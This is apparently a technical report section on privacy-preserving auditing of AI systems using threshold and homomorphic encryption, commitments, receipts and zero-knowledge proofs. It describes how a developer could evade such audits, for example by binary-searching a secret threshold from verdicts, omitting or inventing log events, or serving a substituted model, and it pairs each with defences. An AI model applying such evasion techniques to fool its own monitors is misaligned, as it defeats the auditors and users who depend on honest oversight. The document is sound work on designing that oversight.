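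Threshold decryption removes the need to trust one organisation with the whole key. It splits the key into shares, usually with Shamir's secret sharing. Suppose the key is the number 20, and any two of three parties should be able to decrypt. A dealer draws a random line that passes through 20 at x = 0, such as 20 + 7x. The parties' shares are the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 27, 34 and 41. In the modular arithmetic that real schemes use, one share reveals nothing about the key. Any two shares determine the line and therefore the key. For example, the first two give 2 × 27 − 34 = 20.

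The parties don't have to reassemble the key to decrypt. In a simplified ciphertext b = as + Δm + e, where s is the key, they only need the product as. Take a = 3, Δ = 1,000, m = 1 and e = 2, so that b = 1,062:

1. The auditor multiplies a by its share and adds random masking noise, say 1. This gives 3 × 27 + 1 = 82.
2. The developer does the same with its own share and noise of −2. This gives 3 × 34 − 2 = 100.
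3. The auditor combines the two results as 2 × 82 − 100 = 64, which is close to the true product of 60.
4. The auditor computes 1,062 − 64 = 998. This is closer to 1,000 than to 0, so the verdict is 1.

Without the masking noise, anyone who saw the auditor's 81 could divide it by 3 to recover the auditor's share. The survey *Computing Blindfolded on Data Homomorphically Encrypted under Multiple Keys* (2020) lists this leak among the main security problems of distributed decryption. But combining the results multiplies the noise, by 2 in the auditor's case. *Arbitrary-Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption with Lower Complexity* (2025) explains that with larger groups, these multipliers can become large enough to make decryption fail.

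*Tulva* (Cini, Guimarães and colleagues, 2026) keeps the multipliers small by choosing the points at which the polynomial is evaluated. Its scheme accepts ciphertexts from the TFHE-rs library and first converts them to a separate key used only for decryption. Only this key is split among the parties. In a test with 512 parties, any 16 of whom could decrypt, the public preparation took 0.5 seconds, each party's contribution took 3.7 milliseconds and combining the contributions took 0.5 milliseconds. The parties don't have to be online together or know who else is taking part. An audit would need far fewer parties and only one decryption per verdict, so the time needed for decryption is negligible.

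The scheme has two limitations that matter for an audit. It needs a trusted dealer, who sees the whole key at the start. Its security proof covers only honestly encrypted or computed ciphertexts, so it gives no guarantee against an auditor who submits malformed ones.

Threshold decryption doesn't stop a party from sending a false value. If the developer in the example had sent −900 instead of 100, the result would have been −2, and the verdict would have changed from 1 to 0. Random codes prevent this because the developer doesn't know which bits to change. With a third share, the auditor can also decrypt twice, once with the developer's help and once with the third party's, and compare the results.

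| Who holds the key | Who can read the log, besides the developer | What the developer can do to the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Nobody | Misreport it, unless the auditor uses codes |
| The auditor | The auditor | Nothing |
| A separate key holder | The key holder and the auditor together | Nothing, unless the key holder helps |
| The developer and the auditor, one share each | Nobody | Block it, or change it unless the auditor uses codes |
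| The developer, the auditor and a third party, any two of whom can decrypt | The auditor and the third party together | Nothing, unless the third party helps |

In every row, the developer can still falsify the log. The last two rows differ in the number of key shares. With two, the developer's share is always necessary, so nobody can read the log without its knowledge, but it can refuse to decrypt a verdict it expects to be bad. A refusal is visible, and a regulator could treat it as a failed audit. Two shares are therefore attractive where the law can compel the developer to cooperate, while three are better where it can't.

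### Attacks that use decrypted results

The usual security proofs for FHE assume that an attacker sees ciphertexts but never a decrypted result. That is true of the server in Banno and colleagues' protocol. An auditor who receives verdicts does see decrypted results, which makes new attacks possible.

The danger is clearest in CKKS, whose decrypted results still contain their noise: m + e = b − a·s, where s is the secret key. Anyone who has the ciphertext (a, b) and sees this result can subtract it from b to get a·s. Each decryption gives another equation for s, and enough equations reveal the key. The usual defence is to add a lot of random noise before releasing the result. According to *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (2024), threshold decryption already needs more noise than this defence does, so a threshold CKKS system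 only has to meet the threshold requirement.

TFHE rounds its result to a bit, which removes the noise. But the noise is occasionally large enough to make the bit wrong, and an attacker who notices these errors can learn something about the key. An auditor who breaks the protocol could also alter a ciphertext slightly and see whether the answer changes. The key holders can reduce these risks by releasing only the verdict bit, choosing settings that make errors extremely rare, and replacing the key after a fixed number of decryptions.

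### Which secrecy arrangements the protocols serve

The published FHE protocols fit best when the auditor owns the specification and hides it from the developer. They also hide the log from the auditor, but they give the verdict to the developer instead of the auditor. Codes or a split key can fix this. The protocols by Henzinger and colleagues and by Karimi and colleagues, which don't use FHE, give the auditor the verdict without either fix.

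The task is easier when the developer shares its specification with the auditor and hides it only from the public. The developer already knows the specification, so it doesn't matter if the returned ciphertext reveals something about it. A credible verdict still requires either taking the key out of the developer's sole control or using codes.

None of these protocols works when the developer hides the specification from the auditor, because in each one the party that runs the rules knows them. In Karimi and colleagues' system, several computers share the monitor's work, and all of them know the specification. The developer could run the secret rules on its own log, but then it would be certifying itself. For the auditor to run rules it can't read, the developer has to encrypt the transition table as well as the log. An auditor that rents a cloud server and doesn't trust the cloud company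 with its rules also has to encrypt the table.

### Encrypting the automaton as well

An evaluator with an unencrypted table knows which two old values feed each state's new value, so it needs one multiplexer per state. With an encrypted table, it doesn't know which of the m old values to fetch. For each state, it has to look up the next state's value for input 0 among all m values, which takes m − 1 multiplexers. It then does the same for input 1 and uses the label to choose between the two results. The number of multiplexers per input bit rises from m to

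m × (2(m − 1) + 1) = m(2m − 1) ≈ 2m².

The glucose rule, with 390 states, would need 303,810 multiplexers per bit instead of 390. At 0.9 microseconds per multiplexer, as in the earlier tests, a nine-bit reading would take about 2.5 seconds instead of 5 milliseconds, which is still fast enough for one reading a minute. But the rule about external messages in a moving window, with 161,701 states, would take 13 hours per label instead of 0.15 seconds.

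For large automata, the evaluator instead keeps the current state as an encrypted number and uses it, with the label, to look up the next state in an encrypted table of 2m entries. This takes 2m − 1 multiplexers and about log₂ m circuit bootstrappings, one for each bit of the new state's number, so the work grows roughly in proportion to the number of states rather than to its square. If a circuit bootstrapping takes as much computation as 1,000 multiplexers, this method takes less above about 55 states. On the 32-core workstation, which can run many multiplexers at once, the break-even point would be nearer 450 states. The moving-window rule would take about a second per label.

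These are estimates, since none of the monitoring papers tests an encrypted table. Encrypting the table also prevents the evaluator from skipping states that the automaton can't have reached, a shortcut that made Block fast on the timed glucose rules. The size of the table still reveals the number of states, unless the owner pads it with unused ones. The auditor still has no evidence that the hidden rules ever raise an alarm.

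### How noise reveals the rules

When the key holder isn't supposed to know the rules, the returned ciphertext can reveal something about them, because along with the verdict it contains noise that depends on how the evaluator computed it. In the toy scheme with whole numbers, for example, noise of 7 and 5 became 12 after addition and 35 after multiplication. A key holder that encrypted the bits itself knows the 7 and the 5, so it can infer from noise of 35 that the evaluator multiplied.

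Banno and colleagues therefore add a fresh encryption of 0 to the verdict before returning it. The bit stays the same and the random part of the ciphertext looks new, but the old noise remains, mixed with the new. They argue that the old noise reveals nothing by assuming that TFHE has shielded randomness leakage (SRL) security. Roughly, this means the encryption stays secure even if an attacker sees the randomness of a computed ciphertext, provided that fresh randomness shields it.

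There is reason to avoid relying on this assumption. Gay and Pass (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Circular Security*, proved under a standard assumption that a related scheme, GSW, resists this kind of leakage. They only conjectured that it still does when an attacker also has encryptions of the scheme's own keys in a cycle. Hopkins, Jain and Lin, in *Counterexamples to New Circular Security Assumptions Underlying iO*, then constructed explicit counterexamples to a version of the conjecture. These counterexamples are not attacks on the monitoring protocol itself.

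The assumption also may not fit the task. SRL security concerns an attacker who wants to read encrypted data without the secret key, but the client in the monitoring protocol has the key and can calculate the noise exactly. An audit in which the developer has the key needs the stricter standard set by *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2023), under which the result must reveal nothing about the computation even to someone who has every key.

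Sanitisation is a more direct remedy. It removes everything from a ciphertext except the message, so that the result looks like a fresh encryption. Earlier methods for TFHE were impractical because they either repeated the bootstrapping or added randomness throughout it. *Practical TFHE Ciphertext Sanitization for Oblivious Circuit Evaluation* (Hwang, 2025) describes a method that needs one ordinary bootstrapping, with light randomisation before and after it. The auditor has to sanitise only the verdict, so this probably adds some tens of milliseconds.

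A malicious developer could also generate a malformed public key that makes the returned ciphertext reveal more. Banno and colleagues rule this out by assuming the client generates its key honestly. Hwang replaces that assumption with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the public key is well formed without revealing the secret key.

Some designers accept the leak. *Private Collection Matching Protocols* (2022) presents an implementation without extra protection, on the grounds that the noise is far too small to hold the server's data. This argument is less reassuring in an audit, where the most valuable secret may be a single nine-bit threshold.

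### Working out the rules from the verdicts

A perfectly sanitised verdict still carries information. Suppose a classifier gives each reply a score from 0 to 511, which takes nine bits, and the rule forbids any reply that scores at or above a secret threshold. A developer that sees the verdicts and can start new sessions finds the threshold by repeatedly halving the range. If the threshold is 300, the search goes like this:

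| Session | Score tried | Verdict | Possible thresholds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 0 | 257–512 |
| 2 | 384 | 1 | 257–384 |
| 3 | 320 | 1 | 257–320 |
| 4 | 288 | 0 | 289–320 |
| 5 | 304 | 1 | 289–304 |
| 6 | 296 | 0 | 297–304 |
| 7 | 300 | 1 | 297–300 |
| 8 | 298 | 0 | 299–300 |
| 9 | 299 | 0 | 300 |

With a threshold of 512, the rule would never fire. Each session starts from a clean state, which is necessary because a violation is permanent. Without restarts, the developer can try 0, 1, 2 and so on in a single session until the verdict changes. This takes up to 512 events and leaves one violation on the record.

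A developer can guess that the secret rule contains a threshold and use its own inputs and verdicts to look for the number, without identifying the whole automaton. Banno and colleagues argue that a client can't identify the automaton from its inputs and verdicts, because no finite number of checks singles out one automaton. This is true if the client knows nothing else, since some larger automaton will always agree with every check so far and differ later.

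The argument also requires that the client not know the automaton's size. Suppose the developer knows that a rule has three states and three labels, like the consent rule. Two different automata with at most three states each must give different verdicts on some log of four events or fewer. Each event has eight possible combinations of labels, so 8⁴ = 4,096 sessions of four events are enough to identify the rule completely.

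The server's response time could reveal the automaton's size, because larger automata generally take longer to run. The server can hide this by always replying after the same delay.

The best defence against probing is to keep the verdicts from the developer, which is another reason not to give it sole control of the key. The developer must eventually learn of violations to fix them, but the auditor can wait and report on many sessions together. If the developer gets one verdict a week, the nine-step search takes nine weeks. The auditor can also forbid restarts and change the threshold from time to time.

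### What the verdicts reveal about users

Users face the opposite risk, because the auditor knows the rule and wants to learn about the log. Suppose the auditor applies the consent rule and the verdict changes at event 7. It learns that the agent had received personal data, that the user had not consented since then, and that event 7 sent a message outside. If the auditor also knows which customer the agent was serving then, it has learned something about that customer. Karimi and colleagues prove that the parties learn nothing beyond the sequence of violations, but this doesn't rule out inferences drawn from the sequence itself.

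If a rule stays violated once it is broken, its verdicts reveal little information. A log of 1,000 events can produce only 1,001 different sequences of verdicts, or about 10 bits. But the auditor chooses what those bits reveal. An auditor who applied the rule "never mention this person" separately to every user's log would get a list of the users whose logs mention that person. Encryption doesn't prevent this, so someone other than the auditor should approve the specification. Computing one verdict over many users' logs also reveals less about each user.

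Differential privacy limits what a published result reveals about any one record. A randomised procedure K is ε-differentially private if, for any two inputs D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[K(D′) ∈ S].

With ε = 1, changing one record can make any output at most about 2.7 times as likely. The usual way to achieve this is to add random noise in proportion to the result's sensitivity, which is the most that changing one record can change the result.

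In *Differentially Private Runtime Monitoring*, Finkbeiner and Scheerer (2026) add this noise automatically, using software that determines how much one event can influence the monitor's outputs and where to put the noise. This is harder when an event affects outputs at several points in time. In their example of user ratings, the monitor publishes statistics based on a three-day average that it updates daily, so each rating affects three averages. For longer windows, they arrange the data in a binary tree, add noise once to each subtotal and reuse the noisy subtotals. This gave more accurate results than adding noise to every input when each time slot held many values, but noise on the inputs worked better when each slot held only one.

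They tested the method on synthetic data from three bus lines, with ε = 1 and 1,500 runs. The reported crowding closely matched the true figures during the day. At night, when there were fewer passengers, the results varied more from run to run. Preparation happens only once, before the monitor starts. It took 12 milliseconds instead of 5 for the bus monitor, and 1.4 seconds instead of 0.6 for the slowest of seven specifications.

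Differential privacy protects users from people who read the published statistics, but not from the monitor, which reads everything unencrypted. An audit would therefore use it alongside encryption. For example, the auditor could publish a noisy weekly count of sessions that broke a rule. If one event can change the count by at most 1 and ε = 1, the published figure for a true count of 40 would be between 35 and 45 more than 99% of the time.

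A single verdict is much harder to protect with differential privacy. One event can change the verdict from 0 to 1, and with ε = 1 no procedure can be right more than 73% of the time for both outcomes. Differential privacy therefore works for a rule about how often a model is rude, but not for a rule that a single dangerous answer would violate.

The guarantee also covers only individual events. Finkbeiner and Scheerer say their method can hide a driver's single detour but not the daily commute. In an audit, it would hide one flagged message but not a user whose messages the rule flags every day. To protect all of a user's activity, they suggest first running a monitor that reduces each person's data to one event.

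With FHE, the evaluator can easily add random noise to an encrypted count. But if the evaluator is also the auditor, it knows the noise it added and can subtract it once it sees the result. The noise would then have to come from the key holders, or from several parties who each add some.

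## Whether the log and the computation can be trusted

Encryption hides the log from the evaluator but doesn't ensure that the log is accurate. Banno and colleagues prove that the decrypted verdict equals the automaton's output on the decrypted labels. If the developer encrypts false labels, the verdict will be correct for those labels but may be wrong about what the system did.

The paper's threat model doesn't cover a developer that submits a false log, because its malicious client only tries to learn the specification. The paper leaves protection against a malicious server to future work, which is expected to require tools such as zero-knowledge proofs. An audit has to guard against both, since a developer gains directly from a false log and an auditor that the developer pays has a reason to return lenient verdicts.

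In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) distinguish computational integrity (the stated program produced the output from the stated input) from data integrity (the input came from the stated source). A proof of the source can show that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that the report is accurate. An audit needs both kinds of integrity, and FHE does not provide either.

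| How a system that broke the rules gets a clean verdict | Who gains | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The log omits the events that broke a rule | The developer | Commitments, and receipts that users compare with the log |
| The log contains events that never happened | The developer | Signatures from users and tool operators |
| The encrypted labels don't match the text | The developer | Zero-knowledge proofs that tie labels to committed text |
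| The log comes from a different model from the one deployed | The developer | Receipts, and proofs of inference |
| The evaluator runs a different function, or none | An evaluator that wants to save computing time, or an auditor that wants to please the developer | Verifiable FHE, repeated runs or test logs |

### Commitments and receipts

A commitment is a short string that fixes a text without revealing it. The simplest kind uses a hash function H, which turns any input into a short string so that nobody can find two inputs with the same result. To commit to an event m, the developer picks a random number r and publishes C = H(r, m). Many events are short, so without r anyone could hash guesses such as "yes" and "no" and see which one matches C.

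A hash chain fixes the order of the events. Each link combines the previous link with the next commitment:

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, Cₜ).

If the developer later changes event 500, every link from 500 onward changes too, and anyone who kept a copy of a later link will notice. The chain does nothing about an event that the developer never put in the log, so somebody outside the company has to know that the event took place. For a reply, that person is the user:

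1. The developer sends the user the reply, the random number r and a signed receipt with the commitment C and the event's number.
2. The user's software computes H(r, m) from the reply it received and checks that the result equals C.
3. At the end of the day, the developer arranges all the commitments in a Merkle tree. It hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. It publishes this last hash, the root.
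4. The user asks for proof that the receipt's entry is in the tree. If the developer can't supply one, the signed receipt is evidence of the omission.

For a log of a million events, the proof in step 4 consists of only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with the usual 32-byte hashes. The auditor must use the same root as the users, since otherwise the developer could show the users a complete tree and the auditor a censored one.

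In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) objects to signed receipts because they come from the party under suspicion. This is a good objection to a receipt that identifies which model ran, because the user can't check that. It is weaker against a receipt for text, which the user has just read and can therefore check.

### Dropping one event in a thousand

Suppose the developer leaves one event in a thousand out of the log, and each user checks a receipt with probability p, independently of the others. If the developer drops k events, the chance that at least one user catches it is

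1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Share of receipts checked | 10,000 events, 10 dropped | 100,000 events, 100 dropped | 1,000,000 events, 1,000 dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | almost certain |

The chance of detection depends almost entirely on the number of checks. About 3,000 random checks give a 95% chance, whether the log holds a hundred thousand events or a hundred million. For a popular model, 3,000 is a tiny share of the users.

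A single omission is much harder to detect than repeated ones. If the developer drops only the one reply that explained how to make a nerve agent, and users check 1% of receipts, the chance of detection is 1%. Receipts therefore do little against one disastrous omission unless the users' software checks every receipt automatically, which it could do at 640 bytes per check.

The calculation also assumes that the developer can't predict who will check. A user who asked for help with a weapon is unlikely to report that the conversation is missing from the audit. If all 1,000 dropped events come from one user's account, the chance of detection drops to the chance that this one user checks. The auditor can raise the chance of detection by opening ordinary-looking accounts, making requests that should trigger labels, and checking its own receipts. Some events have no outside witness, such as an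 agent's hidden reasoning or a call to a tool the developer runs itself.

### Events that never happened

Receipts reveal missing entries but not extra ones, because nobody checks the log for a conversation that never took place. Under the consent rule, the developer can hide a violation by inserting one extra entry, "the user agrees", between the arrival of the personal data and the message that leaks it.

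A signature from someone other than the developer prevents this. If the user's device signs every message it sends, a consent without a valid signature doesn't count. Tool operators can sign their answers too. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) warn that the company behind an agent may invent tool results to steer what the agent does next, and that existing zero-knowledge proofs for language models cover only the model's own computation. A bank's signature on an account balance would show that the balance came from the bank, but not that it was correct. A developer can still create fake users with their own keys, and their conversations could lower the measured proportion of rude replies, but fake users can't consent on behalf of a real one.

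### Proving that the labels match the text

At this point the auditor has a commitment C to each event and an encrypted label d, and nothing yet connects the two. A zero-knowledge proof can do so. It convinces the auditor that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. If L is the agreed labelling program, the developer proves that it knows an event m and a random number r for which

C = H(r, m) and d is an encryption of L(m).

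The amount of computation the proof requires depends on L. If L only looks for a tool's name in a tool call, it is a short program, and proving that it ran correctly should be manageable. The proof must also cover the encryption of the label, and the encrypted label takes up 48 KB in the monitoring protocol. No published system appears to combine these parts for a language model's log, so the total computation required is unknown.

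If L is a neural network, the proof takes much longer. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) gives proving times for GPT-2, an old family of small language models, on 32 processor threads. For a text of 16 tokens, the proof took 104 seconds with the smallest model, which is about the size of a typical text classifier, and 526 seconds with the large one. Proving time grew more slowly than text length, increasing by a factor of about 1.8 when the text went from 4 to 32 tokens.

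At these speeds the developer can't prove every label, but it can prove a random sample. The developer first sends all the encrypted labels, and the auditor then chooses which ones the developer must prove. As with receipts, if one label in a thousand is false, about 3,000 proofs give a 95% chance of finding a false one. At 104 seconds each, those proofs would take 87 hours on one such machine.

The proof shows that the agreed classifier, L, produced the label, but the classifier may still be wrong. The developer has to know L to produce the proof. If the auditor instead keeps its classifier secret and runs it on encrypted text, the developer proves only that the ciphertext contains the committed text, so the proof doesn't involve a neural network.

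### Proving which model ran

A proof of inference shows that a particular model produced a particular output. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, then proves that each reply follows from those weights and the prompt. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents such a system, FlashProve, and suggests that it could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

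Song lists substitutions that save a provider money, such as a smaller model at busy times, lower-precision weights, skipped layers, a shortened context or a cached answer to a similar question. These matter less for an audit of outputs because, if the receipts are sound, the log contains what users received, whichever model wrote it. The model's identity matters when the verdict is used to certify a named model, or when the auditor wants to apply last month's results to this month's service.

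Proofs of inference have become much faster. *DiFR* (2025) cites 803 seconds for zkLLM, a 2024 system, to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, and extrapolates to 18 days for a 2,000-token reply. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a 4,096-token sequence from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, and reports a speedup over zkLLM of 40 to 64 times per parameter and token. The 18-day figure exaggerates the gap because it assumes a separate pass for every token, whereas a prover that already has the finished reply can process all the tokens together.

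*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that needs less computation. The provider commits to all the network's intermediate values, then reveals only those along one path through it. Song also checks samples, but inside a proof meant to hide the weights.

| System | What the proof covers | Time to prove | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
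| zkLLM | One inference by Llama-2-7B | 388 s | Yes |
| FlashProve | By default, one token after a 1,024-token text, from Llama 4 Maverick | About 9 s on average, in batches | Yes |
| Solberg | Every token of a 4,096-token sequence from Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s | No |
| Song | Random samples of the computation for a reply from Qwen3-0.6B | 450 s | By design |
| *Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs* | One path through the network | 5.8 ms to commit, then well under 1 ms per opened value | No |

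Sampling makes even the slower proofs practical. If a developer answers 1% of requests with a different model, an auditor who demands proofs for 300 randomly chosen committed replies has a 95% chance of catching the developer. By Solberg's figures, 300 proofs of 4,096 tokens each would take under eight hours on one GPU and cost about $19.

Each of Solberg's proofs reveals a little about the model's weights, and about 20,000 proofs would expose a secret model. At 300 proofs a day, that would take 67 days, so the system is meant for models whose weights are already public.

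The proofs apply to a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary floating-point arithmetic gives slightly different results on different hardware. Solberg's whole-number version picks the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. If the mismatches were independent, the two would agree on all of the first 20 tokens only about 5% of the time. An honest developer that serves the ordinary version therefore couldn't prove most of its replies, and would have to deploy the whole-number version to do so.

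Song's method works with the ordinary version but has to tolerate small differences. At its default settings, a provider can skip just under half of the computation on every reply and still pass. Tightening the tolerance from 50% to 10% requires 6.6 times as many samples.

### Checking the evaluator

Verifiable FHE keeps the evaluator from skipping the computation and returning a freshly encrypted "no violation" by attaching a proof that the returned ciphertext is the result of the agreed function. Zama's *Verifiable FHE Bootstrapping using SNARKs* describes one way to do this with a SNARK, a short proof that is much faster to check than repeating the computation. For a secret specification, the auditor commits to the automaton at the start and later proves, in zero knowledge, that it ran that automaton. The same proof would stop an auditor from submitting a label from the log for decryption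 instead of the verdict.

Verifiable FHE is still extremely slow. *Proving Correct Execution of TFHE's Bootstrapping using plonky2* (Tremblay Thibault, 2025) reports proving a single TFHE bootstrapping in just under 20 minutes on a rented high-performance server. The bootstrapping itself takes about 13 milliseconds on one processor core, so proving it takes roughly 90,000 times as long, even on a bigger machine. The proof is about 200 kB and takes less than 10 milliseconds to check. *Verifiable Bootstrapping from Lattice-based Folding* (Deo and Tremblay Thibault, 2026) gets a smaller proof, but proving and checking are both much slower.

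A rough estimate for the consent rule shows how far this is from practical use. A bootstrapping takes almost as much computation as 100 multiplexers, so if proving time grows in proportion to the computation, each multiplexer adds about 12 seconds of proving time. Reverse needs up to 192 multiplexers per event for this rule. For each event, running the automaton would take the evaluator up to 25 milliseconds on one processor core, and proving that it had done so would take up to 38 minutes on the larger server.

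Proofs for other encrypted operations are faster. *Practical SNARGs for Matrix Multiplications over Encrypted Data* deals with matrix multiplications, which take up much of an encrypted classifier's time. The prover needs only seconds for matrices just large enough that checking the proof is faster than doing the multiplication unencrypted. In *Laminate*, Peshawaria, Liu and colleagues (2025) add proofs to a family of schemes for exact whole-number arithmetic, but they say it is still a challenge to make checking faster than local computation.

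Until the proofs improve, an audit can use checks that take less computation. A second organisation that knows the specification, such as a regulator, can repeat the computation on the same ciphertexts and compare the results. Homomorphic evaluation needs no secret key, and without added randomness it gives the same ciphertext each time. But some TFHE software uses floating-point arithmetic, which can round differently on different systems, so the two organisations should run the same program on the same type of processor.

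The regulator can also test the evaluator by writing logs that break the rules, encrypting them with the public key and mixing them with the real ones. The evaluator can't tell them apart because all the logs are encrypted. If it skips a tenth of the logs and returns "no violation" for those, its chance of skipping none of 44 planted violations is about 1%. This catches an evaluator that skips logs on its own, but not one that is working with the developer, since the developer can tell it which logs are real.

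### Can AI oversight be zero knowledge?

Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) show in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that for some checks, no protocol can be both reliable and private without an extra assumption such as a signature.

They study claims whose truth depends on an outside source, which they call an oracle. The oracle can be a doctor's judgement, a laboratory test or a website. A prover has a public claim x and secret data w, and wants to convince a verifier that a public checking procedure D accepts them:

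Dᶠ(x, w) = 1.

The f means that D can query the oracle while running. The prover and the verifier can query it too. In one example, a company claims to have designed a molecule that passes every safety test. The molecule's structure is secret, but anyone who wants the molecule tested must submit its structure.

Their main theorem is that some checks of this kind have no private protocol, even if the verifier can run for as long as the full check would take. The theorem rules out even a weak form of privacy, in which the verifier may learn much about the secret but can't recover a complete valid w.

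The proof uses a table of random entries, with one row for each possible molecule and one column for each test. The claim is that some row contains only passes. If the claim is false, a cheating prover can pick a row at random, pretend that it contains only passes, and otherwise behave exactly like an honest prover. The verifier sees the same messages as it would if the row did contain only passes, so it can detect the lie only by asking the oracle about that row. A verifier that reliably catches cheats must therefore also ask about the prover's row when the prover is honest, which requires knowing which molecule the row stands for. Chiesa and colleagues show that, for large tables, the chances of rejecting a true claim, accepting a false one and exposing the secret must add up to at least 0.36, so no protocol can make all three small.

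Debate doesn't help. In a debate, two AI systems, at least one of them honest, argue opposite sides before a judge. If both know the secret, the dishonest one can reveal it to the judge. If only one knows it, the opponent and the judge together are equivalent to a single verifier, so the theorem applies again.

The second theorem shows that signatures help. The oracle signs each question together with its answer. The prover runs the check, keeps the signed answers to itself, and proves in zero knowledge that it holds a complete record in which every signature is valid and the check succeeds. The verifier never has to question the oracle about the secret. This requires only a secure hash function, and the verifier's work grows only with the logarithm of the length of the check. The prover does more work because it has to run the check and prove the result. All parties must trust the signer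 to sign only genuine answers and, because it sees every question, to keep the questions private.

The impossibility theorem doesn't apply to rules that don't depend on facts outside the log. One example is "at most two transfers", if the log records every transfer. Another is a rule that uses a fixed classifier, because running the classifier is an ordinary computation. Other rules need an oracle because they depend on outside facts, such as whether the user really consented, whether the bank really returned that balance or whether an expert would call a reply dangerous. The theorem doesn't show that every such rule is impossible to check privately, since its proof relies on a table of random answers and human judgements aren't random. But it does mean that an auditor can't count on a general method for doing so without signatures or a similar assumption. If a rule needs an expert's opinion,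 the expert has to read the text, even if the log stays hidden from the auditor.

The second theorem also suggests a simpler design, without FHE, for a developer that already knows the specification. The developer can run the automaton on its own unencrypted log and prove in zero knowledge that the committed, signed events produce the verdict. A developer that doesn't know the specification can't write such a proof, so keeping the specification secret from the developer still requires encrypted computation, and the developer can only prove claims about the data it supplies.

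## Real-time auditing or summaries: what the computation costs

Auditing in real time can mean that the evaluator processes events as fast as they arrive, and adding machines solves that problem. It can also mean that the evaluator delivers a verdict before the model's output reaches the user. That depends on how long one event takes to process from start to finish, and adding machines helps much less.

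### Stopping an output before it arrives

An early verdict is useful only to someone who can withhold the system's output. In an audit, only the developer can do that. The evaluator computes the verdict but can't read it, because it is encrypted.

The developer therefore has to learn whether each output broke the secret rule, which is enough information to find a nine-bit threshold in nine sessions. Another company could run a gateway that drops forbidden replies without telling the developer, but the developer could pose as a user and see which replies arrive. The service would also depend on the audit, because replies would either stop or go out unchecked if the evaluator or the key holder went offline.

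The delay can be short if the labels are ready-made. The 390-state glucose rule then takes about 5 milliseconds per event with Reverse and 207 with Block, plus the time to encrypt and send the labels and decrypt the verdict. That is fast enough for bank transfers and most chat replies. But even a classifier as small as BERT-base takes about 5 seconds on eight H100 GPUs to process 100 words under encryption. Holding an action until the verdict arrives is therefore realistic mainly for tool calls, where the developer can supply the labels and a short wait does little harm.

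An audit that only reports violations just has to keep pace. It can even fall behind in the afternoon and catch up at night.

### A billion events a day

The estimates that follow extrapolate from the glucose tests.

Suppose a service handles 50 million conversations a day with 20 events each, which makes a billion events, and the developer labels each event with nine bits. On the 32-core workstation from 2022, the 390-state rule took 5.44 milliseconds per nine-bit value with Reverse. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the auditor needs

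10⁹ × 0.00544 / 86,400 ≈ 63 workstations.

By the same calculation, Block would need about 2,400 machines at 206.78 milliseconds per event. The consent rule takes roughly a millisecond per event with Reverse, so it would need about 12. These figures assume that events arrive evenly through the day. If traffic in the busiest hour is twice the average, a live audit needs twice as many machines.

Both totals are probably too high in another respect, because the tests ran one log at a time and left much of the workstation idle. Reverse took about 1.5 microseconds per multiplexer on the 390-state rule but only 0.9 on the largest rule, which kept all the cores busy. If an evaluator that runs many conversations at once also takes 0.9 microseconds, it would need 37 workstations instead of 63.

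Block has more to gain from serving several conversations on one machine. In the tests with the counting automaton, converting the state's number took 182 milliseconds per block when the number had four bits and 236 when it had nine. The time rose by only about 30% while the number of bits more than doubled, which suggests that each bit had its own core and the other cores were idle. The glucose rule needs at most five conversions per event, so a 32-core machine could probably serve six conversations at once, which would reduce the number of workstations from 2,400 to about 400.

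All of this assumes that the labels already exist. If the evaluator has to find exact words in encrypted text, each token takes 17 bits instead of nine, and a 390-state automaton needs about 10 milliseconds per token with Reverse. That many states is enough for roughly 20 tokens of forbidden text. Classifiers take far longer:

| Work per event | Time per event | Machines for a billion events a day |
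|---|---|---|
| Nine ready-made labels, Reverse | 5.44 ms | 63 workstations |
| Nine ready-made labels, Block | 207 ms | 2,400 workstations |
| Exact matching in 128 encrypted tokens, Reverse | 1.3 s | 15,000 workstations |
| BERT-base classifier on 128 encrypted tokens | 24.6 s on one A100 | 285,000 A100s |
| Llama-3-8B classifier on 128 encrypted tokens | 21.6 s on eight RTX PRO 6000s | 2 million RTX PRO 6000s |

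You et al. (2026) measured the classifier times, which are among the fastest published. An auditor could plausibly run an encrypted automaton over every event of a large service, but not an encrypted classifier.

### Sending the encrypted labels

The volume of data may be a bigger obstacle than the computation. Each label travels as a TRGSW ciphertext, which consists of six TRLWE ciphertexts, each with two polynomials of 1,024 coefficients. At four bytes per coefficient, that makes

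6 × 2 × 1,024 × 4 = 49,152 bytes

for a single bit. An event with nine labels takes 442 KB, and a billion events take 442 TB a day, or 41 gigabits per second around the clock. Without encryption, the same labels would fit in 1.1 GB.

Exact matching is worse because each token takes 836 KB. At 50 tokens a second, a model would generate 334 megabits of encrypted labels per second for each user.

The developer can halve the traffic by using seeds. Half of every TRLWE ciphertext is a polynomial of random numbers, which the developer can generate from a short seed. It then sends the seed instead of the polynomial, and the evaluator regenerates the numbers with almost no computation. *YATA* (Matsuoka and Sato, 2026) uses the same method to shrink the bootstrapping key that its chip reads from memory. The sender must encrypt with the secret key, because encrypting with the public key produces a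 polynomial that depends on that key and can't come from a seed. Seeds therefore suit the original protocol, in which the client holds the secret key, but not an audit in which a separate organisation holds it.

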